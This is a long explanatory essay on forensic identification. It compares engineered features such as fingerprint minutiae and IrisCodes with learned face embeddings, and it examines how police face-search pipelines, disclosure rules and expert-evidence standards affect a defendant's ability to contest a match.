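# From Named Features to Learned Embeddings in Forensic Identification: Contestability, Expert Testimony and Error Attribution

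## How a machine comparison becomes part of a criminal case

Forensic identification is the attempt to link a trace of a crime, such as a fingerprint, a recorded voice or a face on camera, to a particular person. Computers help by comparing the trace with samples from people whom police can already name. Older systems compared engineered features, measurements that designers defined in advance, such as the position and angle of a fingerprint ridge ending. Most current systems compare embeddings. A trained neural network turns each image or recording into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, so that samples from the same person have similar lists. These networks are far more accurate than the systems they replaced, but they may also have made a match harder to challenge. How much that matters depends on how police, prosecutors and courts use the output.

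Face recognition is the most familiar case. In a 2023 guide published by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, Clare Garvie dates the first US police system to 2001, in Florida. By 2016 more than a quarter of the country's police departments could search a face database. *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure* (Lesley, 2026) lists fourteen wrongful arrests that followed false face matches. Lesley writes for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which wants a ban on police use, but the count includes only publicly known cases, so the true figure could well be higher.

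### One pair of faces, or twelve million

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) distinguishes two operations that often go by the same name. Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that benchmarks face recognition algorithms.

One-to-one comparison, or verification, checks whether a person is who they claim to be, such as a traveller presenting a passport at a border gate. The software finds the face in each of the two images, aligns it and converts it into an embedding, which engineers also call a template. A comparator then computes a similarity score from the two embeddings. The system's owner sets a threshold, and any score at or above it counts as a match. A match is false if the images show different people. The false match rate is the share of different-person pairs that reach the threshold.

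A similarity score is not a probability that two images show the same person, and scores from different products do not share a scale. Grother gives several algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm scored the pair 6803.72, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm scored it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score so high. A 2014 product scored the pair 2521, which was a failure because nearly half of all pairs of strangers would score at least as high. A reader can therefore learn very little from the number on a police printout without the name of the algorithm and some record of how often strangers reach that score.

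A search for an unknown person is a one-to-many comparison. The software compares an image of that person, called the probe, with every entry in a database of known people, called the gallery. There is no claimed identity to check, and the person in the probe may not be in the gallery.

Searching a gallery is more likely to produce a false match than making a single comparison. Suppose a system falsely matches one pair of strangers in a million, roughly the rate Apple claims for unlocking its phones. The risk for a single phone is small. But if the same system searches a gallery of 12 million mugshots, a size NIST uses in its tests, for someone who is not in it, the expected number of false matches is the gallery size times the false match rate, or 12,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 12. This is only a rough average, because the false match rate varies with age, sex and region of birth, and is much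 higher for twins.

### From a camera still to a charge

Suppose a ceiling camera records a man robbing a shop, and the detective doesn't know who he is. The New York Police Department's published policy, *Facial Recognition* (2026), sets out what should happen next.

The detective submits one or more images with a case number. A specially trained investigator, in effect an analyst, chooses one as the probe or sends them back as too poor to use. The choice matters because accuracy falls with blur, bad light, a turned head or a hat. According to NACDL's guide, the United States has no nationwide minimum quality standard. A poor probe can miss the right person or, worse, score highly against someone else, as Grother shows with a face of just 32 by 24 pixels.

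The analyst may then edit the probe. NYPD policy allows brightness correction, cropping and rotation, but forbids any change that affects "biometric identifiers". The department's analysts have gone much further in the past. *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Privacy Information Center, Electronic Frontier Foundation*, written by Frascella, Kunkler and colleagues in support of a New Jersey defendant, describes analysts pasting another person's eyes into a probe and using a cloning tool to build a left cheek and a whole chin. The algorithm cannot separate the suspect's face from the additions, so it computes the embedding from both.

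The police then search a gallery of photographs. New York's gallery holds only arrest and parole photographs, and excludes those from arrests that a court has sealed. Other agencies search driving licence photographs, or use the company Clearview AI, which has a database of billions of images from the internet. The choice of gallery determines who can come under suspicion by mistake. A New Yorker with no arrest record cannot appear in the department's ordinary search, but might appear in Clearview's if they have a photograph online.

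The software returns a candidate list, the highest-scoring gallery entries in rank order. Many systems list only candidates above a threshold, according to the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), but investigators often work without one. Grother's illustration has eight candidates, with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A threshold of 3.0 would leave only one candidate. With no threshold, the software returns eight faces whoever is in the probe image. Biometrics expert Michael King told the New Jersey Supreme Court in *State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, J., 2026) that police may also set the threshold low just to fill the list.

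This is why the same technology can truthfully be called both superb and unreliable. Recent algorithms perform remarkably well when the right person is in the gallery. Grother put his own 2004 portrait among 12 million others and searched for it with a 2014 photograph taken in full profile, and algorithms ranked the portrait first, with a high score. But if the right person is absent and no threshold is set, the false alarm rate is 100 per cent. The analyst who receives the list usually does not know whether the right person is in the gallery.

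The analyst now compares each candidate with the probe by eye. NYPD policy lists the features to examine: eyes, ears, nose, mouth, chin, lips, eyebrows, hairline, scars, marks and tattoos. Nameable features therefore enter the case as part of the human comparison, but they don't explain why the software ranked one man first and another eighth. The comparison is also harder than it looks, because people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces and the software has selected faces that resemble the probe.

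Other analysts review the choice, and a supervisor approves it or sends it back. Under NYPD's 2020 procedure, *Facial Recognition Technology*, the analyst who compared the faces also checked the candidate's background. The 2026 policy appears to assign that check to the detective. If so, it is an improvement, because an analyst who sees a record of shop robberies next to a photograph may choose the candidate whose record fits the crime instead of the one whose face matches. The detective receives a "possible match report" with the probe image and a warning that the match alone does not justify an arrest.

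The detective's next step varies, but a common one is a photographic line-up, in which a witness looks at the candidate's picture among several "fillers", people whom nobody suspects. If the witness picks the candidate, the detective can cite the identification in a warrant application, and a prosecutor can bring a charge. But the software selected the candidate out of thousands or millions of people because he looks like the person on camera, and a witness who remembers the robber's face may pick him for the same reason. The line-up therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. In at least one wrongful arrest that Frascella and colleagues describe, the witness picked the person the software had wrongly matched.

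By this stage, the search may no longer appear in the paperwork. Lesley reports that officers sometimes write only that they identified the suspect through "investigative means".

### Why a lead escapes testing

Police departments insist that a face match is an investigative lead, which detectives use to decide where to look. It is not supposed to supply probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest. The Indiana Intelligence Fusion Center's *Facial Recognition FRS Privacy Policy* gives the same warning in capital letters. Trial evidence, by contrast, is what the prosecution presents to a jury to prove guilt, and the defense may challenge it.

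The distinction has a sensible basis. Detectives often follow anonymous tips and hunches, and no court demands an error rate for a hunch, because the case depends on whether good evidence turns up afterwards. However, the consequences for the defendant depend on a few legal rules.

Some of these rules govern what the prosecution must hand over. Discovery is the disclosure of information to the other side before trial. Its breadth varies by state, and in New Jersey, as Fasciale explains, the basic test is whether the material is relevant. The *Brady* duty, from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), is constitutional and binds prosecutors nationwide. They must disclose evidence that favours the accused and is material to guilt or punishment, including evidence that would damage a prosecution witness's credibility.

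Other rules govern what a jury may hear from an expert. Under the 1923 *Frye* test, which New York and California still follow, an expert's method must be generally accepted in its field. Federal courts and most states apply some version of the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision. The judge considers whether the technique can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it errs, what standards control its use and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. *Daubert* interprets Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied.

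*Frye*, *Daubert* and Rule 702 apply only when somebody offers expert evidence, so a prosecutor who leaves the face search out of the trial never has to satisfy them. No expert defends the score, no judge asks for the error rate, and the jury hears from the witness who picked a photograph. Prosecutors have good reason to do this, since most courts that have touched on the question assume that the relevant scientists do not accept face recognition as reliable. Perversely, the method's weakness as evidence helps keep it out of the hearing where that weakness would be exposed. In NACDL's guide, Garvie concludes that calling face searches "leads" has largely shielded them from the courts for more than 20 years.

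Disclosure is then the defendant's main way to examine the search, and the label is an obstacle here too. In one murder case, the State of New Jersey argued that the technology was "not relevant" and so not subject to disclosure, but the state's highest court rejected that argument in June 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Under *Brady*, a defendant who complains of suppressed evidence generally has to show a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result, which is hard to do for a candidate list that the defence has never seen.

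The prosecution's case is strongest when the later evidence is independent of the search. If police find the stolen cash and the robber's jacket in the candidate's flat, it hardly matters whether his name came from an algorithm or an anonymous caller. The case is weakest when the only support is a line-up or a detective's quick look at two photographs, because the identification then depends mostly on the search, however the report labels the result.

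### Secrets and numbers without meanings

Even a defendant who learns about the search may not be able to find out how the software reached its score. One of two reasons is withheld opacity, which means that the system's owner keeps its workings secret. In 2019, for example, New York prosecutors declined to give a man accused of stealing socks information about the face search that had led to him, because they said it would violate trade secret protections. A judge can remedy this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure.

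Intrinsic opacity remains even after full disclosure, because the learned numbers have no stated meaning. If the vendor handed over everything, the defence might find that the 212th number is 0.031 in the probe's embedding and 0.029 in the defendant's. The closeness of these values would have helped to raise the score, but neither the defence nor the vendor could point to a part of the face that the 212th number measures, so a witness would have nothing to look at and dispute. With a fingerprint, by contrast, a witness can look at the print and check whether a ridge ends at a given position and angle.

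Arguments in court tend to treat the secrecy of a system's code and the difficulty of interpreting its learned numbers as the same problem. Frascella and colleagues call face search systems black boxes, and write that nobody can know exactly how they reach their conclusions without looking at the source code. Access to the code would end the secrecy, but it would not give meanings to the numbers that a network learned from examples. The police are also not always clear about what they are using. When NYPD revised its policy, it deleted a statement that its face recognition software does not use artificial intelligence or machine learning, after public comments that the terms lack standard definitions.

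This process raises three practical questions for the man in the mugshot. Can he challenge the match, and with what material? Who can testify about it, when the analyst did not compute the score and the engineers who built the network cannot say what its numbers represent? If he is the wrong man, can anyone trace the error to the probe, the gallery, the algorithm, the analyst or the line-up?

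## Features people chose: what they let an outsider check

Designers defined engineered features in advance, so anyone with the definition and the image could repeat the measurement. How much this helped a defendant varied a good deal among fingerprints, irises and faces.

### Fingerprints as lists of points

A minutia is a place where a ridge of skin ends or splits in two. A whole fingerprint may have 75 to 175 of them, according to the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, which investigated the FBI's misidentification of Brandon Mayfield after the 2004 Madrid bombings. A latent print, the accidental kind found at crime scenes, usually shows far fewer, because only part of the fingertip leaves a mark and the surface may smear it.

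Wegstein's *Automated Fingerprint Identification*, an early technical note from NIST's predecessor, described a procedure for comparing minutiae by computer, using the coordinates and direction of each one. NIST later released free software to do this, and *NFIS2 Software* (2021), a set of teaching slides from the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga, explains how it works.

The program MINDTCT finds the minutiae. It maps the direction of the ridges across the image and flags areas where low contrast or sharp curves make detection unreliable. It then turns every pixel black for ridge or white for valley, and scans for small pixel patterns that show where a ridge ends or forks. It deletes points that are probably false, such as those caused by pores. The output is a text file with one line per minutia, giving its position, direction and quality.

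Another program, BOZORTH3, compares two of these lists. People put their fingers down at different angles, so the coordinates of two prints rarely line up. For each pair of minutiae within a print, the program records the distance between them and the angle each makes with the line joining them. These values stay the same if the print moves or turns. The program looks for pairs in the other print with nearly the same values, links compatible pairs into clusters, and computes a score from the size and number of the clusters.

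BOZORTH3 ignores whether a minutia is an ending or a fork. The FBI's search system at the time of the Mayfield case ignored this too, which allowed for examiners sometimes having to guess the type in a poor print. The examiner who checks the candidates does compare types and also counts the ridges between points.

### A challenge to one point

Suppose an examiner reports that five minutiae in a latent print from a plastic bag correspond to five in a suspect's inked print. Real identifications usually rest on more, but five are enough to show the method. The invented coordinates below are in millimetres. The suspect's print sits 10 mm further right and 5 mm higher on its page, so the last column gives the distance between each pair of matched points after subtracting that shift.

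| Point | Type | Latent print | Suspect's print | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ending | (2.0, 3.0), 40° | (12.1, 8.0), 42° | 0.10 mm |
| B | Fork | (5.0, 7.0), 75° | (15.0, 12.2), 74° | 0.20 mm |
| C | Ending | (8.0, 3.0), 110° | (18.1, 7.9), 113° | 0.14 mm |
| D | Fork | (4.0, 10.0), 60° | (14.0, 15.1), 58° | 0.10 mm |
| E | Ending | (7.0, 9.0), 95° | (16.8, 14.1), 97° | 0.22 mm |

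All five points correspond within a tolerance of 0.3 mm and 5 degrees. The distances between pairs of points also agree. For example, A and B are 5.0 mm apart in the latent print and 5.1 mm apart in the suspect's.

The defence hires its own examiner, who enlarges the latent print around point E. When a ridge really ends, the ridges on either side bend inwards to fill the space. Here they run straight on, and the ridge seems to resume on the far side of a crease in the bag. The defence examiner concludes that the ridge never ended and the crease left a gap in the print, so the count falls from five points to four. The drop is proportionally larger for a program that compares pairs of points, because five points make ten pairs and four make only six.

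The feature at E may hurt the prosecution's case by more than lowering the count. The suspect's inked print shows a genuine ending at E. If the ridge in the latent print continues there, the two fingers differ, and under the standards the FBI followed, a single real discrepancy is enough to exclude a suspect. The prosecution's examiner might reply that the line beyond the crease belongs to a second touch of the same finger. Jurors can look at the enlargement and decide which explanation fits it better.

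This challenge works because the defence examiner can name the feature, locate it on the print, and check how the result changes without it. But neither examiner can say how often a stranger's finger would have the four remaining points in the same arrangement. That would require counting such features in a population, and critics complained that this research was lacking, according to the Inspector General's review.

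### Irises and the arithmetic of coincidence

IrisCode, an iris recognition method invented by the Cambridge computer scientist John Daugman, comes with an estimate of how often irises from different people match. Daugman (2004) explains the steps in *How Iris Recognition Works*. A camera photographs the eye in near-infrared light, which brings out texture even in dark brown irises. Software finds the inner and outer edges of the iris and fits a grid that stretches with the pupil, so that a patch of tissue keeps roughly the same coordinates in bright and dim light.

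The software then applies Gabor wavelets at many positions and sizes. These are filters shaped like a short ripple that fades at the edges. Each filter produces two numbers, which record where the light and dark bands in the patch fall relative to the ripple. The software keeps only their signs, writing 1 for positive and 0 for negative. It computes 2,048 bits in total, plus an equal number of mask bits that mark areas hidden by eyelids, eyelashes or reflections.

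To compare two irises, the software calculates the Hamming distance, the share of usable bits that disagree:

Hamming distance = usable bits that disagree ÷ usable bits compared

IMA's *Statistically Secure Identities*, an explainer from a British mathematics institute, compares 1101 with 1010. They differ in three of four positions, so the distance between them is 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75. If an eyelash hid the last position, the software would leave it out and the distance would be 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67.

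Two images of the same eye should have a small distance. For different eyes the expected distance is 0.5, because each bit is equally likely to be 1 or 0, so unrelated bits agree half the time. The important question is how far below 0.5 the distance between two different eyes might fall by chance.

Daugman's page at the University of Cambridge reports 9,060,003 comparisons between different irises, with a mean distance of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.0317. If all 2,048 bits were independent, like tosses of a fair coin, the standard deviation would be only √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 2,048), or about 0.011. The real spread is wider because neighbouring bits often record the same furrow in the iris. Working backwards from that spread gives the effective number of independent tosses:

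N = 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.0317² ≈ 249

Comparing two different eyes is therefore like tossing a fair coin 249 times and counting the heads. The binomial distribution gives the probability of each count. Adding up the probabilities for every distance up to 0.333 gives a chance of about 1 in 16 million that two different eyes would be that close. For distances up to 0.300, the chance is about 1 in 10 billion. The closest pair among the 9.1 million comparisons had a distance of 0.334, about what the binomial distribution predicts.

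These odds are for a single comparison and, as with faces, the risk of a false match grows with the size of the gallery. The software also tries seven rotations of each pair, in case the person's head was tilted, and keeps the best result, which makes a false match roughly seven times as likely. At a distance of 0.300, the chance of at least one false match in a search of a million irises is about 7 × 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000, or 1 in 1,400. Daugman therefore recommends a stricter threshold for larger databases: 0.33 for a single comparison, but 0.27 for a million.

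In *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, Daugman also adjusts the distance score for the number of visible bits, moving it closer to 0.5 when fewer are available. A score of 0.30 stays at 0.30 if 911 bits were usable, but becomes 0.40 if only about 228 were. So a defendant faced with an iris match could ask how much of the eye was visible, how many rotations the software tried and how large the database was, and an expert could recalculate the odds from the answers.

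The binomial curve has held up well in large tests. In the same paper, Daugman compared 632,500 irises from a border-control database in the United Arab Emirates with one another, about 200 billion pairs. The smallest distance between different eyes was about 0.26. Daugman invented the method and had an interest in its success, but a separate test sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security found a similar minimum, about 0.28 in 1.7 billion comparisons.

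The figure of 249 still depends on the image as well as the eye. *Iris Recognition* (2020) found that the effective number of tosses fell from at least 536 to 123 as image resolution dropped. With 123 tosses, the binomial formula puts the chance of two different eyes disagreeing in a third or less of their bits at very roughly 1 in 10,000. An expert who quotes Daugman's odds for a low-resolution image could be wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. A threshold translates into a false-match probability only if the distribution of scores between strangers stays the same, an assumption that *Searching for doppelgängers* examines directly.

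An IrisCode bit is also harder to show to a jury than a ridge ending, because it has no everyday name and few jurors could look at an eye and judge the sign of a filter response. But the bit does have an exact definition and a place on the iris, and an expert can mask it and recompute the distance between the two codes.

### Faces, from landmarks to eigenfaces

Face recognition began with features that anyone could name. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) traces it to Woodrow Bledsoe's work in the 1960s, in which people marked landmarks on photographs by hand. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automated system in 1973. These systems compared distances between points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. A defence expert could object that the software had misplaced the corner of the mouth, move the point and recompute the distances. But the distances also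 change when the person turns their head.

Later systems described texture. The local binary patterns method compares each pixel with its eight neighbours and writes 1 for a neighbour at least as bright and 0 for a darker one. The eight bits form one of 256 patterns. The software counts the patterns in each patch of the face and compares the counts with those from another photograph to produce a similarity score. The patterns mean little to a layperson, but an expert can cover the patch around the left eye and see how much the score changes.

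Eigenfaces, which Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland introduced in the 1990s, complicate the story. Their method starts with a collection of face photographs, computes the average face, and then finds the patterns of light and dark that account for most of the variation around it. Each of these patterns is an eigenface. The software approximates a new photograph as

face ≈ average face + w₁ × eigenface 1 + w₂ × eigenface 2 + …

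and compares people by their weights, w₁, w₂ and so on. Nobody chose what the seventh eigenface should measure. It might reflect a mixture of lighting, jaw shape and hairline, so its weight is about as hard to name as a number in an embedding. Features without names therefore entered face recognition well before deep networks did. Eigenfaces are simpler in one respect, though. Each weight is just a weighted sum of pixel values, so anyone with the eigenfaces can work out exactly how much each pixel contributed.

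Defendants could challenge these older face systems on many points, partly because the systems were so often wrong. Daugman's 2004 paper cites tests in which even the best algorithms had error rates of 43 to 50 per cent on mugshots taken at least a year apart.

Older voice comparison also relied on features people chose, such as pitch and formants, the resonant frequencies that help distinguish one vowel from another. An opposing expert could find the same vowel in the recording and measure it again.

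### Secret matchers and disputed points

Commercial systems were not open just because their features could be named. NIST's *Using 'Minutiae' to Match Fingerprints Can Be Accurate*, on a 2006 test of 14 vendors, describes their techniques for turning fingerprint images into minutiae as "generally proprietary". A defendant could therefore know what a minutia was without knowing how a particular product had found or scored it. When the systems had only one finger to compare, they did better with full images than with minutiae in the standard public format. Route Fifty's *Digital formats not optimal for fingerprint matching* (2006) reports that the most accurate formats in the test were the proprietary ones.

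The human part of the process could be just as hard to check. At the time of the Mayfield case, FBI examiners did not have to record which details matched, and the second examiner only had to write "verified" on the notes, with a signature and date. The Inspector General found that other laboratories had similar rules. An independent examiner could still compare the two images again without the vendor's code or the FBI's notes. I think this is the most valuable thing minutiae offered the defence, but it only helped defendants who could get the images and pay an examiner.

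Many countries tried to make identification more objective by requiring a minimum number of matching points. *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) reports that 44 of 73 countries in a 2011 INTERPOL survey used such a standard, and 24 of those required at least 12 points. No validation study supported these minimums, and critics quoted in the Inspector General's review called them little more than educated conjecture. A simple count also doesn't account for how clear each point is or how rare the arrangement is.

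Britain abandoned its 16-point standard in 2001, and the FBI also rejected any fixed minimum, leaving the decision to the examiner's judgement. Relying on judgement may be better science, but it can make an identification harder to challenge. Under a 12-point rule, a defendant who discredits one of 12 points defeats the identification. Without the rule, the examiner can reply that the other 11 are enough.

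Examiners also disagree about which points are present. In *Interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2016) gave 170 examiners 22 pairs of prints each, from a pool of 320 pairs. They asked the examiners to mark every minutia they saw in the latent print, and about 12 examiners marked each one. The researchers treated marks within 0.38 mm of one another as the same minutia and calculated how often other examiners had marked it too.

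When an examiner marked a minutia, on average 63 per cent of the other examiners had marked it too. The figure was 70 per cent in areas that the examiner considered clear and 47 per cent in unclear areas. Of the 10,324 distinct locations marked, 41 per cent were marked by only one examiner. Ordinary casework would probably show more agreement, because the researchers deliberately chose many borderline prints and some participants were new to the marking software. But Ulery and colleagues point out that there is no way to establish a "correct" set of minutiae for a latent print, so a majority of examiners could be wrong.

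This disagreement gives a defence examiner good grounds to dispute a point, but the prosecution can challenge the defence examiner's markings on the same grounds. The disagreement can also decide the outcome. In their 2014 paper on the same experiment, Ulery and colleagues found that examiners typically moved from "inconclusive" to a positive identification at between six and nine corresponding minutiae. Some examiners tended to mark more points than others, and this tendency alone had a standard deviation of 2.8 minutiae.

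A high count did not guarantee a correct answer either. In the experiment's 582 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners made one false identification. That examiner had marked 14 corresponding minutiae, more than enough for a 12-point standard. Another examiner could have checked those 14 points one by one, but the error could not be detected from the count alone.

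## Learned embeddings: how they work and why their numbers have no stated meaning

Nobody has defined the numbers in a face embedding the way fingerprint experts defined a ridge ending. Developers choose the structure of the network, the training photographs and a formula that penalises mistakes. A computer then adjusts the network's millions of internal settings until the penalty stops falling.

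### Training on names alone

Developers start with a large collection of photographs, each labelled only with the person's identity and not with a description of features such as the nose or jaw. Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, studied a network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. Kim and colleagues list a more recent training set with 42 million images of 2 million people. Most of these photographs come from the web, and software assigns many of the identities, so some are wrong.

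The first step, alignment, still uses features that anyone can name. Software shifts each face so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard places. If the software mistook a shadow for an eye, an expert with the landmark positions could see the mistake.

The network passes the aligned image, often 112 by 112 pixels, through dozens of layers of calculation. The early layers respond to edges and textures in small patches, and later layers combine those responses over larger areas. The output is the embedding, typically 512 numbers. Unlike eigenfaces, a deep network has no fixed weight for each pixel, because the effect of one pixel on the embedding depends on the other pixels.

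At first the network's settings are random and the embeddings are useless. A formula called the loss function measures how bad they are. The computer changes every setting slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over millions of images.

FaceNet, a 2015 network from Google, used the triplet loss. Each training step takes three photographs: an anchor A, another photograph P of the same person, and a photograph N of someone else. If d is the distance between two embeddings and m is a margin that the developers choose, then

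loss = max(0, d(A, P)² − d(A, N)² + m)

Suppose the squared distance is 0.5 between A and P, the two photographs of the same person, and 0.6 between A and N, which show different people. With a margin of 0.2, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. Training therefore continues to pull A and P together and push A and N apart, even though N is already further from A than P is. If the squared distance between A and P stayed at 0.5, the loss would reach zero once the squared distance between A and N reached 0.7, and this triplet would have no further effect on training.

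Random triplets often teach the network very little, because most strangers already look different enough. According to Kim and colleagues, the best systems now mostly use a loss that compares each photograph with everyone in the training set at once. The software keeps a reference direction for each person, which is another list of 512 numbers, and adjusts it along with the network. ArcFace, a widely used loss of this kind, depends on the angle θ between an embedding and the right person's reference direction, and the angle θⱼ to each other person j:

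loss = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ + m)) ÷ ( e^(s·cos(θ + m)) + Σⱼ e^(s·cos θⱼ) ) ]

The loss is close to zero when the embedding's direction is much closer to the right person's than to anyone else's. The constant s controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in angle. The margin m makes the task harder by adding to the angle for the right person.

For example, suppose the training set contains only two people, s is 10, and an embedding lies 40 degrees from the right person and 60 degrees from the wrong one. With no margin, the fraction in the brackets is 0.93 and the loss is 0.07, so further training would change the network little. With a margin of 30 degrees, the formula uses 70 degrees instead of 40, so the fraction falls to 0.17 and the loss rises to 1.77. Training therefore continues until photographs of each person form a tight cluster with a clear gap around it.

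When training ends, developers discard the reference directions and keep the part of the network that computes embeddings. This part works for people who were not in the training photographs, so police can add a new mugshot to the gallery without retraining the network. Voice recognition systems and some fingerprint systems use the same design.

### How two embeddings become one score

The software usually rescales each embedding so that its length is 1. It then multiplies the first number in one embedding by the first number in the other, does the same for the remaining 511 pairs, and adds up the products:

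cosine similarity = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x₅₁₂y₅₁₂

This sum equals the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. *Attributes Shape the Embedding Space of Face Recognition Models* (Leroy, Mastropietro and colleagues, 2025) reports average distances for several networks on a standard set of photographs. For one ArcFace network, these correspond to a cosine of roughly 0.7 for photographs of the same person and almost exactly 0 for strangers. Commercial products may report the result on another scale, as with the Idemia score of 6803.72 for John Lennon.

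Although the score is a sum of products, finding the largest products does not reliably explain a match, as an example with only two numbers shows. Suppose one face has the embedding x = (0.6, 0.8) and the other has y = (0.8, 0.6), and both embeddings are then rotated by 45 degrees.

| | x | y | First product | Second product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.96 |
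| Rotated | (−0.14, 0.99) | (0.14, 0.99) | −0.02 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

With the original embeddings, a witness could testify that the two numbers contributed equally to the score. After the rotation, which changes neither the photographs nor the score, the witness would have to say that the second number contributed more than the whole score and the first slightly reduced it.

Rotating two 512-number embeddings in the same way leaves their dot product unchanged. If R is a rotation matrix, then RᵀR is the identity matrix, so (Rx)·(Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x·y. A vendor could apply R to every embedding in the gallery, and to every probe, without changing any score or candidate list. The 212th number in the defendant's embedding would almost certainly change, though, and so would its contribution to the match score. The score alone therefore gives no coordinate a privileged meaning.

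Rotating a fingerprint image also changes the coordinates of every minutia, but an examiner can still point to the ridge endings in the print. An embedding consists only of coordinates, so the examiner has no such features to point to.

The loss functions have the same symmetry. The triplet loss depends only on distances, and ArcFace depends only on angles. Rotating the embeddings and reference directions together leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss does not favour putting "width of the nose" in one coordinate. The network's structure and the method used to update its weights do treat coordinates separately, and might favour some axes over others. A trained network could also have a meaningful direction that runs across many coordinates, but this would have to be tested.

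### What researchers found in the numbers

Parde and colleagues tested whether identity depends on particular coordinates, which they call units. Using about 22,000 images of 3,531 people, they kept a random subset of the 512 units and deleted the rest, repeating this with 50 different subsets of each size. They measured accuracy as the probability that two images of the same person score higher than two images of different people, so guessing would give 0.5.

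Accuracy was almost perfect with all 512 units and still 0.95 with 16. It fell to 0.80 with four units and 0.72 with two, and the choice of units made little difference. The units' responses were barely correlated, so they were not just copies of one another. Every unit carried some information about who the person was. Differences between people accounted for 69 per cent of the variation in a unit on average, and 66 per cent in the weakest unit.

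An accuracy of 0.95 would be far too low for a police search, because in a gallery of a million people roughly 50,000 strangers would score higher than the right person. But the experiment shows why an expert could not challenge one unit of an embedding the way a fingerprint examiner can challenge a single minutia. Removing one of the 512 units would usually change the score very little, and the expert would have no independent reason to call that unit a mistake.

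The embedding contained information that people can name. Using all the units, a simple classifier correctly identified the person's sex in 91 per cent of images, and another formula estimated how far the head was turned to within about seven degrees. Yet sex explained less than half a per cent of the variation in an average unit, and head angle even less. Both corresponded to directions in the embedding, meaning weighted combinations of many units. When the researchers redrew the axes to follow the main patterns of variation, identity information was mostly in the first 150 or so, sex in roughly the next 50 and head angle in the rest.

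An expert could, in principle, rotate the embeddings so that one axis followed the direction for sex, and calculate how much that axis added to a score. The number would be meaningful but not very useful to a defendant, who needs to know why the system matched him, and not other men, with the robber. Most of the information that distinguished individuals lay along axes nobody had named, and Parde and colleagues doubted it could be put into words.

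Some units inside a network are easier to interpret. Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, searched every layer of a face network for units that predicted 40 attributes, such as "eyeglasses" and "pointy nose". A single unit could predict sex, eyeglasses or a hat with about 96 per cent accuracy, though the network was trained only on identity labels. The best single unit for a pointy nose was 65 per cent accurate, and the best for an oval face was 60 per cent accurate.

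These results are compatible with those of Parde and colleagues, who studied only the final embedding. Diniz and Schwartz found that eight well-chosen units from a middle layer often did about as well as the whole layer, but in the last layers they did much worse for most attributes. The information was spread across more units by the final embedding, which is what the software compares.

The finding about eyeglasses should interest a defence lawyer because similar frames might raise the similarity score between a robber and an innocent man. People in the training photographs often wear the same glasses or hat from one picture to the next, so accessories help the network tell them apart. Even if a network encodes glasses, proving that they raised the score in a particular case would require a test on the two photographs themselves.

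These were older networks, but more recent work supports the same general picture. Leroy and colleagues tested five face models on photographs of 1,965 celebrities, with about 30 photographs per person, each labelled for 40 attributes. For each attribute, they compared the distances between people who shared it with those between people who did not. They then calculated how much the attribute varied among photographs of the same person. Smiling, for example, varies much more than baldness.

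The attributes that varied least within a person had the most influence on distances between people. The correlation between variability and influence ranged from −0.57 to −0.66 across the five models. This makes sense, because a stable attribute helps to identify someone, unlike a smile. The embedding is organised partly around attributes people can name, but it is not a list of them. No attribute divided the faces into separate clusters, as identity did.

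Leroy and colleagues also generated artificial faces, changing one attribute at a time. The three models they tested were least sensitive to changes in contrast and lighting, and most sensitive to changes in age and the angle of the head. An expert could use this to argue that an old mugshot or a turned head makes a score less reliable. But the argument would apply to all such photographs and would not identify what went wrong in one comparison. FaceNet was more sensitive than the other two models to every attribute tested, so results for one product may not hold for another.

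### The same map with different axes

If coordinates are arbitrary but the arrangement of faces is not, two networks might learn similar arrangements with different coordinates. *Canonical Face Embeddings* (McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues, 2021) tested this on ten networks with different structures, training photographs and loss functions. For each pair of networks, the researchers used 11,856 images to calculate the linear map that best converted one network's embeddings into the other's. A linear map replaces each number with a weighted sum of the original numbers, so it can rotate, stretch and skew the space but cannot bend it. They then tested the maps on more than 450,000 other images.

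At a threshold that one stranger pair in a hundred would pass, an average of 96 per cent of same-person pairs passed when both embeddings came from the same network. The figure was 95 per cent when the researchers converted one network's embeddings to compare them with another's, and 91 per cent when they limited the conversion to a rotation. The networks had arranged faces in much the same way, although the 212th number in one had no particular relation to the 212th number in another.

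That threshold is far too loose for searching a large gallery, and some pairs of networks did much worse at stricter thresholds. The result still matters because juries may be persuaded by the claim that two different algorithms both picked the defendant. If the two networks arrange faces similarly, they may also confuse the same lookalikes, and the second match would then add less evidence than it appears to. McNeely-White and colleagues measured average accuracy, so a separate test is needed to find out whether networks make the same mistakes.

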